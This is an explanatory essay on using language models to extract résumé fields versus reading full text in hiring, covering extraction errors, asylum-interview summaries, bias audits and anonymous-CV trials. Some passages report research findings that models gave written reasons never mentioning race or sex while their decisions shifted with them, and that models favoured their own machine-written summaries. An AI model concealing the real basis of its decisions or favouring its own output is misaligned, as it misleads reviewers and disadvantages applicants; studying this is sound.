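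Small error rates also build up across a form. If each of ten fields is right 96 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all ten would be right in 66 percent of extracts (0.96¹⁰), so about one applicant in three would have at least one wrong value.

In the worked example, if extraction errors reduce the correlation between the recorded and true values of cue *A* to 0.9, the extract's validity drops from 0.50 to 0.45. Full reading then does better as long as *v* is below about 0.48. A model that reads the full résumé can also misread it, but it avoids the extractor's mistakes because it works from the original text.

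Some wrong values come from badly named fields. In *From Chaos to Automation* (2025), researchers asked a language model to fill in a "Language" field from résumés, and it gave the language of the document instead of the languages the candidate spoke. A value like "English" is plausible, so a format check would not reject it. A one-line definition in the schema would probably have prevented the mistake.

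A free-text summary carries a further risk, because the extractor can add its own opinion. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write almost a million short summaries of invented résumés, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and one on how well the person fitted the job. The facts stayed largely stable when the name changed. The wording of the last sentence varied slightly, mostly in rare, extreme cases, and made a simulated recruiter's decisions less stable without consistently favouring any group. In the terms of the worked example, the extractor had added an irrelevant cue. An employer can avoid this by having the extractor report only facts and leaving the assessment of fit to the rater.

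### Blank fields

A blank field in an extract can mean that the applicant lacks a skill, that she has it but didn't mention it, or that the extractor missed it. A system that turns blanks into "No" or 0 treats all three cases as evidence against her.

How bad a sign a blank really is depends on how likely a qualified person was to mention the skill. Let *p* be the share of applicants who have it and *m* the share of those who mention it, and assume that nobody claims it falsely. Then

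P(skill | blank) = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose half of all applicants can forecast demand. If the job advertisement asked for forecasting and 80 percent of those who can do it say so, an applicant whose résumé doesn't mention it still has a 17 percent chance of having the skill. If the advertisement didn't ask and only 20 percent mention it, the chance is 44 percent, only slightly below the original 50 percent. If forecasters should score 4 and everyone else 0, the best guess for a blank is 0.7 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so entering a 0 would be somewhat harsh when the advertisement asked for the skill and plainly wrong when it didn't.

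Indeed's extractor gives a 0 when a résumé contains no evidence for a criterion. That describes the résumé accurately, but if a fixed formula then adds up the scores, an applicant who said nothing about a criterion gets the same total as one who said she doesn't meet it.

The schema can record "no" and "not stated" as separate values, and the rule that combines the scores can treat them differently. Better still, the employer can send a short question to everyone whose forecasting field is blank, instead of relying on a guess about *m*. Reading the full résumé doesn't help here, because a fact that Elena left out is missing from both the résumé and the extract.

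### Full interviews, summaries and survey answers

No one appears to have published an experiment that gives a model full résumés, gives the same model only the fields from those résumés, and compares both sets of ratings with how people later did in the job. The closest direct comparisons come from research on whether a model can predict how a particular person will answer questions.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. In the study's 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 received different material about each person, then answered a personality test and 150 questions from a national social survey as if it were that person.

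| Material about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly, percent | Correlation with personality scores |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race and similar details | 60.4 | .73 |
| Full interview transcript | 69.4 | .83 |
| Bullet-point summary of the transcript | 68.7 | .82 |
| A random fifth of the transcript | 67.1 | .80 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3 | .82 |
| Transcript and survey answers | 72.8 | .86 |

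Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3 percent, and participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5 percent of the time.

The summary kept 8.3 of the 9.0 points that the full transcript added to the basic details, or 92 percent of the gain, although it left out the person's own way of speaking. A random fifth of the transcript kept about three quarters of the gain. Park and colleagues call these tests of shortened interviews exploratory. The summary's bullet points were also free text, so they could include whatever seemed important about each person, which a closed schema can't do.

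The survey answers, which are closer to closed fields, predicted as well as two hours of conversation. They had an advantage because many came from the same survey as the questions being predicted, although the researchers removed those that overlapped too closely. Employers seldom have fields that suit their purpose so well. Using both sources worked better than using either alone, because the interviews predicted more about people's work, background and religion, while the survey answers predicted more about their attitudes.

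Decision trees that used only structured data were about as accurate as a language model that also read the transcripts. The researchers trained the trees on basic details and survey answers, using other participants' answers to the target questions as examples, and the trees predicted 72.6 percent of answers correctly. Opus 5.5, which had no such examples, needed both the transcripts and the survey answers to reach 72.8 percent. An open model trained on both reached 75.2 percent, so the transcripts still seem to have contained some extra information. An employer could copy the decision-tree method only if it had outcome data on many past hires.

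None of this material helped the model predict participants' choices in five games in which they divided or risked real money. The model's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with the basic details and 0.28 with the full interview. Guessing the average choice in each game also gave an error of 0.28.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a smaller study, found the same for moral choices. A model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. Its accuracy was 40.0 percent with the full transcript, 38.8 percent with a summary and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Guessing the majority answer of the other participants was right 40.7 percent of the time. With so few people, differences this small could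 easily be due to chance.

The full interview transcripts gave GPT-5 no measurable advantage over having no information about the person, so these predictions are not evidence that summaries preserve useful information. Su and colleagues had another model review 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85 percent of them, it found nothing in the transcript that separated the person's choice from the alternatives. In the other 15 percent, it found that GPT-5 had overlooked or misread useful evidence. People had talked about their values and fears in general terms, which seldom indicate what someone will choose in a particular dilemma. The same interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, so how much useful information a document holds depends on the outcome being predicted.

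### One overall score or one for each criterion

Researchers have more often compared ways of scoring a text that the model has read in full than they have studied extraction. Their results are still relevant to extraction, because a closed-field system needs an extractor that can score criteria well.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with human raters on two tasks, rating student essays and judging how well a piece of writing followed its instructions. The table shows how closely they agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1 that reflects how often both put pairs of texts in the same order. The essays were rated on several criteria, and the table gives the lowest and highest figures among them.

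| Task | One overall score | All criteria in one request | One request per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essays | .44 | .39 to .46 | .36 to .50 |
| Essays about a source, first set | .70 | .60 to .70 | .63 to .67 |
| Essays about a source, second set | .63 | .51 to .65 | .52 to .61 |
| Following instructions | .54 | .17 | .46 |

Neither approach was consistently better. Criteria worked relatively well on the persuasive essays, where the guide for the overall score was long and complicated. They worked badly on instructions, where the researchers counted the share of requirements met, weighting them equally. The two models tested, GPT-4o and the open model Llama, did better in most comparisons with separate requests than with one request for everything. When they answered a whole list of yes-or-no questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Adding sample essays and more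 context raised GPT-4o's agreement with humans on every essay criterion.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found that agreement between models and humans varied between essay collections. It was highest on a collection that needed one overall score. On another, which needed six separate scores, the best set-up reached only .321, though criterion scoring did better on a third. Detailed guidelines helped with overall scores, while brief keywords usually worked better for separate criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found more encouraging results for student answers in economics and medical education. Replacing one human rater with a model did not lower agreement within the group on 91 of 103 criteria. The human raters gave no direct overall scores, and the study leaves a fuller test of such scoring to future work. Because the best set-up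 varied, it recommends checking a model against human ratings for each task and criterion before use.

All these studies measure how well the scores agree with human raters, not whether they predict anything. But they show that an employer can't assume its extractor is equally good at every field.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models assess 210 résumés for 14 jobs in six answer formats, from pass or fail to full rankings. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass or fail did. A verdict of "pass" is itself an extract from the rater's assessment, so the inequality applies here too, and an employer that asks only for a verdict can't tell a strong candidate from a borderline one who also passed.

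### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office has tested extraction on real asylum cases. The transcript of an asylum interview can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that uses a language model to summarise these transcripts for the officials who decide the claims.

The pilot ran for two eight-week periods in 2024, in two offices chosen because they were available. In the first period, 60 officials used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The officials logged their own work on 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

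Specialists read every summary before an official could use it, and withdrew the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Officials who had a summary reviewed the transcript 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 percent. A check on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without summaries, but the evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Officials never worked from the withdrawn summaries, so the result applies only to summaries that a specialist has already approved.

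In the Home Office pilot, officials had the transcript as well as the summary, which was designed to aid the decision and not to replace any part of it. No group worked from summaries alone, so the pilot can't show how much worse decisions would be without the transcript. The designers also left page references out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some officials said they saved little time because of this. In a survey that only 26 people answered, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 percent thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23 percent (six people) were not fully confident in it.

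The digital-rights campaign group Open Rights Group reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that all officials who decide claims have had the tool since April. It also reports that the error rate is higher in live use than in the pilot, and that specialists checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. According to replies to information requests cited in Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), 139 of the 203 summaries checked passed and 45 (22 percent) failed. The pilot and live error rates are only roughly comparable because the checks used different criteria. In the pilot, a specialist withdrew bad summaries before officials saw them, but now almost all summaries reach officials unchecked. The tool runs on GPT-4o, which is well behind current models, and a newer model would probably make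 fewer errors.

In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, Norris, the minister then responsible, says that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a similar assurance from the department, along with a promise to publish updated evaluations. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead. That may be too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster. The pilot didn't record how much of each transcript officials read, so it can't show whether Illingworth is right.

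The live checks are also weakest on omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice. Specialists score each summary on whether it left out the most important facts, but according to Illingworth a low score on that criterion can't make a summary fail. A summary fails only if it scores poorly for factual consistency or is judged to be no use for getting to know the case. An official may spot a wrong date by comparing it with other papers in the file, but will discover an omitted arrest only by reading the page where the claimant described it.

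## What full text reveals about group, class and writing style

An extract omits some details that a rater is better off not seeing. Even if the hospital group deletes Elena Marin's name, her full résumé shows that she studied abroad, and its stiff opening paragraph suggests that she grew up speaking another language. The date of her diploma shows her approximate age. A reader may guess that she is a woman because she spent two years nursing a parent, and might guess that she has a disability if she belonged to a patients' association.

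*Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers filling male-dominated jobs were less likely to hire women whose cover letters used less feminine language.

### Guessing a person's group from redacted text

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, took nurses' notes on about 58,000 patients at two American hospitals and deleted the words that stated a patient's race. They then trained programs to tell Black patients from White ones. The best program reached an AUC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. AUC is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

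Some clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle-cell disease, but others came from what the nurses chose to write. Among married women at one hospital, the notes mentioned a husband for 64 percent of White patients and 50 percent of Black patients. One program changed its prediction from Black to White when the researchers added a sentence describing the family as loving and caring. Deleting the 25 most revealing words for each race lowered the AUC for predicting race only from 0.83 to 0.73.

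Forty-two physicians who read ten of the redacted notes guessed correctly 54 percent of the time. Adam and colleagues conclude that human experts can't detect what the programs detect. The survey is weak evidence for that, because the program had no clear advantage over the physicians on those ten notes. The researchers had deliberately picked four that the program got right, four that it got wrong and two on which its prediction was uncertain.

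A program that can infer race does no harm unless it uses the inference. In a simulation, Adam and colleagues invented a treatment that doctors gave to eligible Black patients less often than to eligible White ones, and trained a program on those decisions and the redacted notes. A gap of 10 percentage points in the decisions produced a gap of 3 points in the program's recommendations, and a gap of 30 points produced one of nearly 10. The gap probably shrinks because the program is unsure who is Black. In a simple model,

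gap passed on = gap in the decisions × (*q*₁ − *q*₂),

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average probabilities of being Black that the program assigns to Black and White patients. If these were 0.66 and 0.34, the program would pass on 32 percent of the gap. This applies most directly to raters trained on an employer's past decisions. A general-purpose language model hasn't seen those decisions, though it may have absorbed similar patterns elsewhere.

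Essays also carry information about class. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, analysed essays from almost 60,000 applicants to the University of California. They measured how much each applicant wrote about 70 topics, and separately counted stylistic features such as commas and long words. Topics explained 16 percent of the variation in household income, and style explained 13 percent. Applicants from richer families wrote more about scientific questions, while those from poorer families wrote more about tutoring programmes and managing their time.

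Scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, explained 12 percent of the variation in income. That is about three quarters as much as all 70 essay topics explained, even though an SAT score is a closed field with no prose. The study didn't examine how the university rated the essays.

Employers can easily delete names and spoken languages from résumés. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether this hides a candidate's group. They wrote 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language, and varied only the section on community activities and interests. Nine open models identified which of five groups a résumé was meant to suggest 75.7 percent of the time. Every model was always right when the clues were explicit, but accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent when the clues were faint.

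Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in real applications for teaching jobs. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, they removed names, pronouns, colleges and mentions of spouses, but a statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what remained.

### Audits that change only the applicant's group

To test whether a model acts on such guesses, researchers usually borrow a method from studies of human employers. They submit the same application several times, changing only the details that signal race or sex, and compare the ratings.

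Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications to a Texas school district, each made up of a résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight models rate them from 1 to 5.

An, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT score about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and names (*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, 2024). They later extended the test to five models (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025).

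*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) also asked for a yes or no, but added information about the employer.

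In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested a different kind of model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so a program can find the résumés most similar to a job description.

| Audit | Rating | Result by race | Result by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues, eight models | 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally moderately ahead of White ones | Women moderately ahead |
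| VoxDev, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 to 100 | Black men 0.30 points behind White men; Black women 0.16 ahead of White women | Women 0.45 points ahead |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes or no | White applicants 2.1 percentage points ahead | Men 1.9 percentage points ahead |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Yes or no | From no clear gap to Black applicants 3.0 points ahead | From no clear gap to women 5.8 points ahead |
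| Karvonen and Marks, with employer details | Yes or no | Black applicants up to 12 points ahead | Women ahead, generally by less |
| Wilson and Caliskan, according to HR Dive | Similarity to the job | White names favoured 85 percent of the time | Female names favoured 11 percent of the time |

For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which 108 large American firms contacted White applicants 1.6 percentage points more often than Black applicants.

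### Why the audits disagree

According to Gao and colleagues, older models favoured White men, while newer ones favour either women and Black applicants or no group. The newest OpenAI model they tested, GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear gap by race or sex. But only one of their 14 models dates from 2023, and other audits don't fit the pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured women in the tests by Gaebler and An, as did the 2023 models Gaebler tested in general.

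The three audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they gave it different tasks. In Gao's, the model could answer with only one word, while in Gaebler's it had to write a summary of the candidate before giving scores. The job advertisement may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, describes one test in which nearly all of 22 models favoured women, and another in which ChatGPT reproduced the masculine slant of advertisements in male-dominated fields.

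Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suspect, in the published version of their audit, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, that training meant to correct bias produced the tilt towards women and minorities. If so, Wilson and Caliskan's models may lean the other way because developers train retrieval models differently from chatbots. Wilson and Caliskan's 85 percent is also a measure of how often White names came out ahead, not by how much, so it isn't comparable with a gap of two percentage points.

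Sometimes the way a model is asked to compare candidates creates an apparent gap between groups. When Chen and Xiao made nine models choose between two résumés, minority candidates appeared to be selected only 39 percent as often as Anglo ones. The models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. When they were allowed to declare a tie, seven of them did so at least 94 percent of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. Roy and colleagues cite another 2026 audit, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which ties and order effects were about as large as the demographic effects being measured.

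When the models scored the Sydney résumés one at a time, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. In An and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.30-point penalty for Black men reduced their chance of passing a cut-off of 80 by 1.4 percentage points. At that rate, a difference of 0.13 points would change the chance by about 0.6 percentage points. This conversion is rough because scores cluster differently in each applicant pool.

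An audit of yes-or-no decisions can miss bias if every candidate passes. All the Sydney résumés met every mandatory requirement, and most models shortlisted all of them.

### Bias that simple tests miss

Karvonen and Marks first gave models real résumés with changed names and an instruction not to discriminate. Four open models showed gaps of about two percentage points or less. They then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With details from Meta, one Mistral model's gap in favour of Black applicants grew from 2 to 11 points.

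Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points on the same material. The gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers ran that last test on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. They suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but deleting them made little difference. An employer therefore needs to audit the exact prompt it uses, because a shorter prompt may not show the same gaps.

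Karvonen and Marks found signs of racial bias even without names. They anonymised the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni technology group. Open models favoured applicants with links to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige and specialisms, so race may not explain the whole effect.

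The models' written reasons never mentioned race or sex, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex. A reviewer who read only the reasons would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The researchers also tried removing the information from open models' internal activity instead of from the text. They compared each model's activity on texts about different groups, found the direction in which it differed, and moved the activity to the midpoint along that direction while the model read each résumé. This brought every gap below 2.5 points, including those in the college test. Scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. This method requires access to the model's internal activity, which a typical subscription to a commercial model doesn't provide.

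### Dialect

The audits of names reveal little about how a model reacts to a person's writing style. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that language models of the time were more likely to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, even though the models described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly.

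The models in that study are now several generations old. The newer audits give some reason for optimism about names, but Gao and colleagues changed only the candidates' names, so a null result for GPT-5.4 mini doesn't show that it treats dialects equally. Employers can test this by having the same interview answer written in two dialects and comparing the scores.

### Polish and layout

Style can also affect a score when it signals no group. In their study of invented candidates, Chen and Xiao altered many of the models' decisions by changing only the presentation. They also report the effect of each change separately for one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

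| Change to the résumé | Decisions that changed, percent |
|---|---|
| Layout garbled as if by faulty text extraction | 47.2 |
| Prose polished in the style of an AI model | 40.4 |
| Bullet points turned into paragraphs | 38.0 |
| Padding added | 25.2 |

Qwen wasn't clearly more accurate than simple keyword matching, so other models may rank these changes differently. Some of the instability came from how the researchers formatted their requests. When they used the chat format Llama 3.1 was trained on, it put the stronger candidate first 78.1 percent of the time, up from 62.2 percent, and the share of changed decisions fell from 35.7 to 29.6 percent.

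New wording can correct a mistaken decision as well as cause one. A program whose decisions rarely change can still be inaccurate. A keyword-matching program changed only 4 percent of its decisions but put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time.

### Text written by a model

Polish matters more if the rater favours a particular kind. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models write new opening summaries for 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. The models based each summary on the rest of the résumé. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, and chose between them.

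The researchers measured self-preference as how much more often a model chose its own summary than the human-written one, after adjusting for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. For the larger models, the gap was 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means that it would choose its own summary in 91 of 100 comparisons and the human-written one in 9. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 favoured their own summaries even when human judges had preferred the human-written version.

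Much of what is called "self-preference" may be a general preference for machine-written prose. Only DeepSeek consistently favoured its own summaries in the main tests, by 12 to 15.5 percentage points after the adjustments. GPT-4o tended to prefer DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference for its own summaries over those of the other two models. When the researchers used human judgments to account for quality, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant.

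Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool held two versions of each of five candidates, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the model doing the rating. The model then chose four for interview. Applicants with the model's summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be chosen, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. These figures probably exaggerate the effect on a real shortlist, because the two versions of each candidate differed only in the summary, while real applicants also differ in experience.

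Telling the models to ignore who or what wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 61 percent and Llama's from 79 to 30. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote worked better for all three, reducing the preference to between 23 and 30 percent. But the two small models can outvote the capable one, so an employer would need to check that the panel still picks the better candidate.

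If these preferences persist in newer models, Elena could gain by having a chatbot rewrite her opening paragraph. She wouldn't need to hide any text or invent a skill. An equally good applicant who writes without help, or can't afford the better tools, would be at a disadvantage.

### What extraction removes

Closed fields would hide much of this from the rater. Six years of relevant work would be recorded as 6 whether Elena describes it in bullet points or in stiff prose. In the Sydney résumés, the activities and interests section contained all the clues to a person's group. If the schema had no field for that section, accurate extracts would have been identical for all five groups.

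The extractor, however, has read the full text. Style can have little effect on fields such as years of work or highest degree, although a garbled layout can still cause errors. But a score from 0 to 4 for forecasting is a judgement about prose, so polish, dialect or a college club could affect an extractor's score just as they would a full-text rater's. If the extractor gives Elena a 2 because her English is awkward, the rater can't distinguish that 2 from any other.

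Small biases of this kind add up. If stiff English lowers her scores in ten fields by an average of 0.1 points each, her total drops by one point. Independent random errors of 0.1 points would partly cancel out and typically change the total by only about 0.3 points (0.1 × √10).

None of the audits described here compared a model's bias on full résumés with its bias on fields extracted from the same résumés. The indirect evidence suggests that shortening or structuring a document does little to change bias as long as cues to the person's group remain. In *JobFair* (2024), six of ten models showed significant bias against men, and for eight of the ten the results stayed consistent when the researchers randomly cut or expanded the résumés. Gao and colleagues presented each candidate as a set of labelled fields, including the name, and many models still showed gaps between groups.

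Leaving out the name may not be enough either. Gaebler and colleagues found that hiding names, pronouns and similar details hardly changed the relative rates at which GPT-3.5 approved real applicants from different groups. The model may still have inferred the groups, or the differences may have come from qualifications. Fields in an extract can also be proxies for group. Elena's original extract includes "Degree from this country: No", which reveals a good deal about where she comes from, and a 24-month gap may be more common among women.

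Restricting the extractor to facts may help, since in Nghiem and colleagues' summaries the applicant's name mainly affected the sentence on fit. An employer can also test its extractor on pairs of documents that differ only in style or in signals of group. A fixed scoring rule must give both versions the same total if the extracted fields match. If they don't, the employer can see which field changed, which is much harder when the model gives only an overall verdict on the full text.

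### When clear writing is part of the job

The hospital group might reasonably object that style is sometimes relevant. A logistics analyst writes reports, and one who describes a delivery problem clearly in her application may do the same at work. The essays that Alvero and colleagues studied offer some support for this. Applicants who used more commas and longer words tended to have higher SAT scores, and the link between essays and scores held among applicants with similar family incomes. Hiding style would therefore remove some evidence of ability along with the evidence of class.

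A résumé is a poor test of writing, though, because the applicant may have had help. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and others in which automated writing assistance improved résumés and increased hiring. The quality of the writing in Elena's résumé may show only whether she used such a tool.

If the job requires good writing, the group can ask candidates to write a short report under supervision and score it as a separate criterion. Elena might lose a point there for awkward English, but that shouldn't also lower her forecasting score.

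## When withholding information harms the people it should protect

Hiding a damaging fact can hurt the people it doesn't apply to, because a rater that can't see the fact may judge everyone by the average of their group (statistical discrimination).

Suppose 10 percent of the people in group A and 30 percent of those in group B have a criminal record. In both groups, 80 percent of people without a record succeed in a certain job, and 40 percent of people with one do. An employer that sees records rates people at 0.80 or 0.40. If it can't see them but can tell the groups apart, its best estimate for anyone in A is

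0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76,

and for anyone in B

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68.

| Applicant | Records visible | Records hidden, group guessed | Records hidden, group unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no record | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| A, record | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| B, no record | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| B, record | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

When the employer guesses by group, each group's average rating stays the same, but ratings fall for people without a record and rise for people with one. Members of B without a record drop by 0.12, three times as much as their counterparts in A. A cut-off can make this much worse. If the employer interviews everyone rated 0.70 or higher, it interviews 90 percent of A and 70 percent of B when it sees records, but all of A and nobody from B when it doesn't.

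The employer may also be wrong about the groups. If it believes that nobody in A has a record and 60 percent of B do, it will rate A at 0.80 and B at 0.56, and B's members without a record will lose twice as much. In the last column, the groups are equally large and the employer can't tell them apart, so people without a record lose 0.08 in either group.

### Removing the question about criminal records

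Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, named after the tick-box for convictions on job application forms. The laws mostly delay when employers can ask about convictions. In New Jersey an employer may check an applicant's record after the first interview, and in New York City after a conditional job offer. Employers that expect to reject people with records still have a reason to guess early who has one, because they waste an interview on each applicant they later reject for a record.

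For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in both places, before and after the laws took effect in 2015. They varied whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or White name and whether he had a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about records, so the laws didn't affect them. The researchers could therefore compare how the racial gap changed at these employers and at those that had to drop the question.

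Employers that asked about criminal records were 63 percent more likely to call back applicants without a record. Before laws banned the question on job applications, White applicants to these employers got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterwards, they got 43 percent more. Agan and Starr think employers were relying on exaggerated impressions of how much conviction rates differ by race.

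Doleac and Hansen (2018) report in *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”* that employers in that experiment seemed to treat all White applicants as having no record, so White applicants with convictions gained most. Black applicants with a record also gained, but those without one lost. This resembles the case above in which the employer is wrong about both groups.

Invented applicants can't attend interviews, so the experiment measured only callbacks. Doleac and Hansen studied actual employment from 2004 to 2014, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, to compare places that adopted the laws at different times. Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree became 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job after the laws took effect. For similar Hispanic men the estimate was 2.3 points, with weaker evidence. Both effects were larger when national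 unemployment was high and employers could more easily pass over whole groups. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to work, which is more consistent with employers trying to avoid recent offenders than with a general dislike of Black applicants.

Later studies cast doubt on the employment result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025) corrected laws that Doleac and Hansen had miscoded. The estimates from the Current Population Survey hardly changed, but the much larger American Community Survey now showed no clear effect. The two surveys' estimates differed by more than chance would explain, and the paper found no convincing reason for the difference.

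Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the monthly data to 2019. For young Black men without degrees, the laws were associated with a fall in employment of three to four percentage points up to early 2014 and a rise of about two points after that. Neither the rise nor the effect over the whole period was statistically significant. The early fall came mostly from laws that covered only state government jobs. These laws appeared to cut employment by about ten points, although only about 2 percent of the men held such jobs. Kaestner and Wang suspect that the early result is spurious, but they warn that their study could easily miss a small effect.

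It is also unclear whether the laws help people with records. Kaestner and Wang summarise a Massachusetts study in which the employment of people with records fell by two to three percentage points, and a Seattle study that found no effect. In a national study they also summarise, young adults with convictions became four percentage points more likely to hold a public-sector job. Some employers ignored the law. In the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area, 21 percent of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016.

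The effect on overall employment is therefore unsettled. This doesn't contradict the callback experiment, since someone passed over by one employer may find work with another. Ranking applications is much like deciding whom to call back, so Agan and Starr's result is more relevant here.

### Giving people a way to prove the guess wrong

Revealing a fact may stop people from guessing about it. Doleac and Hansen cite a study by Wozniak in which Black employment rates rose by 7 to 30 percent when employers required drug tests, though many people had expected the tests to hurt Black applicants. The tests let those who didn't use drugs prove it to employers who would otherwise have judged them by race.

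A test helps a group only if the group scores better than employers already assumed. Doleac and Hansen also describe work by Autor and Scarborough on a national firm that introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants tend to score lower. The workers it then hired were more productive, and the racial mix of its staff didn't change. Its managers had presumably assumed a difference about as large as the tests measured.

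This is a reason for the hospital group to add a supervised forecasting test before removing any information. If its recruiters have doubts about foreign engineering degrees, a good test score might reassure them, but hiding the name of Elena's university won't as long as they can tell that she studied abroad.

### Anonymous résumés in France and Sweden

Anonymous résumés hide which group an applicant belongs to, which should make guessing harder. The French public employment service tried them for ten months in 2009 and 2010, in eight of France's roughly 100 departments. It invited firms with more than fifty employees to take part, according to *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, an account by J-PAL, the research network that helped run the trial. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon randomly chose which participating firms received anonymous résumés and which received ordinary ones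 (*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, 2015).

Firms that received anonymous résumés, which omitted details such as name, address and age, became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. According to The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work*, a news report on the early results, the chance of an interview fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 22 for people of foreign origin or from deprived areas and rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6 for everyone else, widening the gap from 2.5 percentage points to about 12.

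This happened partly because of which firms volunteered. J-PAL reports that even with ordinary résumés, participating firms hired more people from groups that usually face discrimination than firms that declined did. The trial therefore tested anonymity mainly on firms that needed it less, and J-PAL suggests a compulsory scheme might have had different results.

Behaghel and colleagues' other explanation is that recruiters may have been making allowances that anonymity then prevented. A recruiter may hold a year without work against an applicant less if his name and address suggest that he had a harder time finding a job. Without the name and address, the recruiter counts the year fully against him. France had passed a law on anonymous résumés before the trial but never issued the regulations to enforce it, and the government dropped the policy in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination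 in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*.

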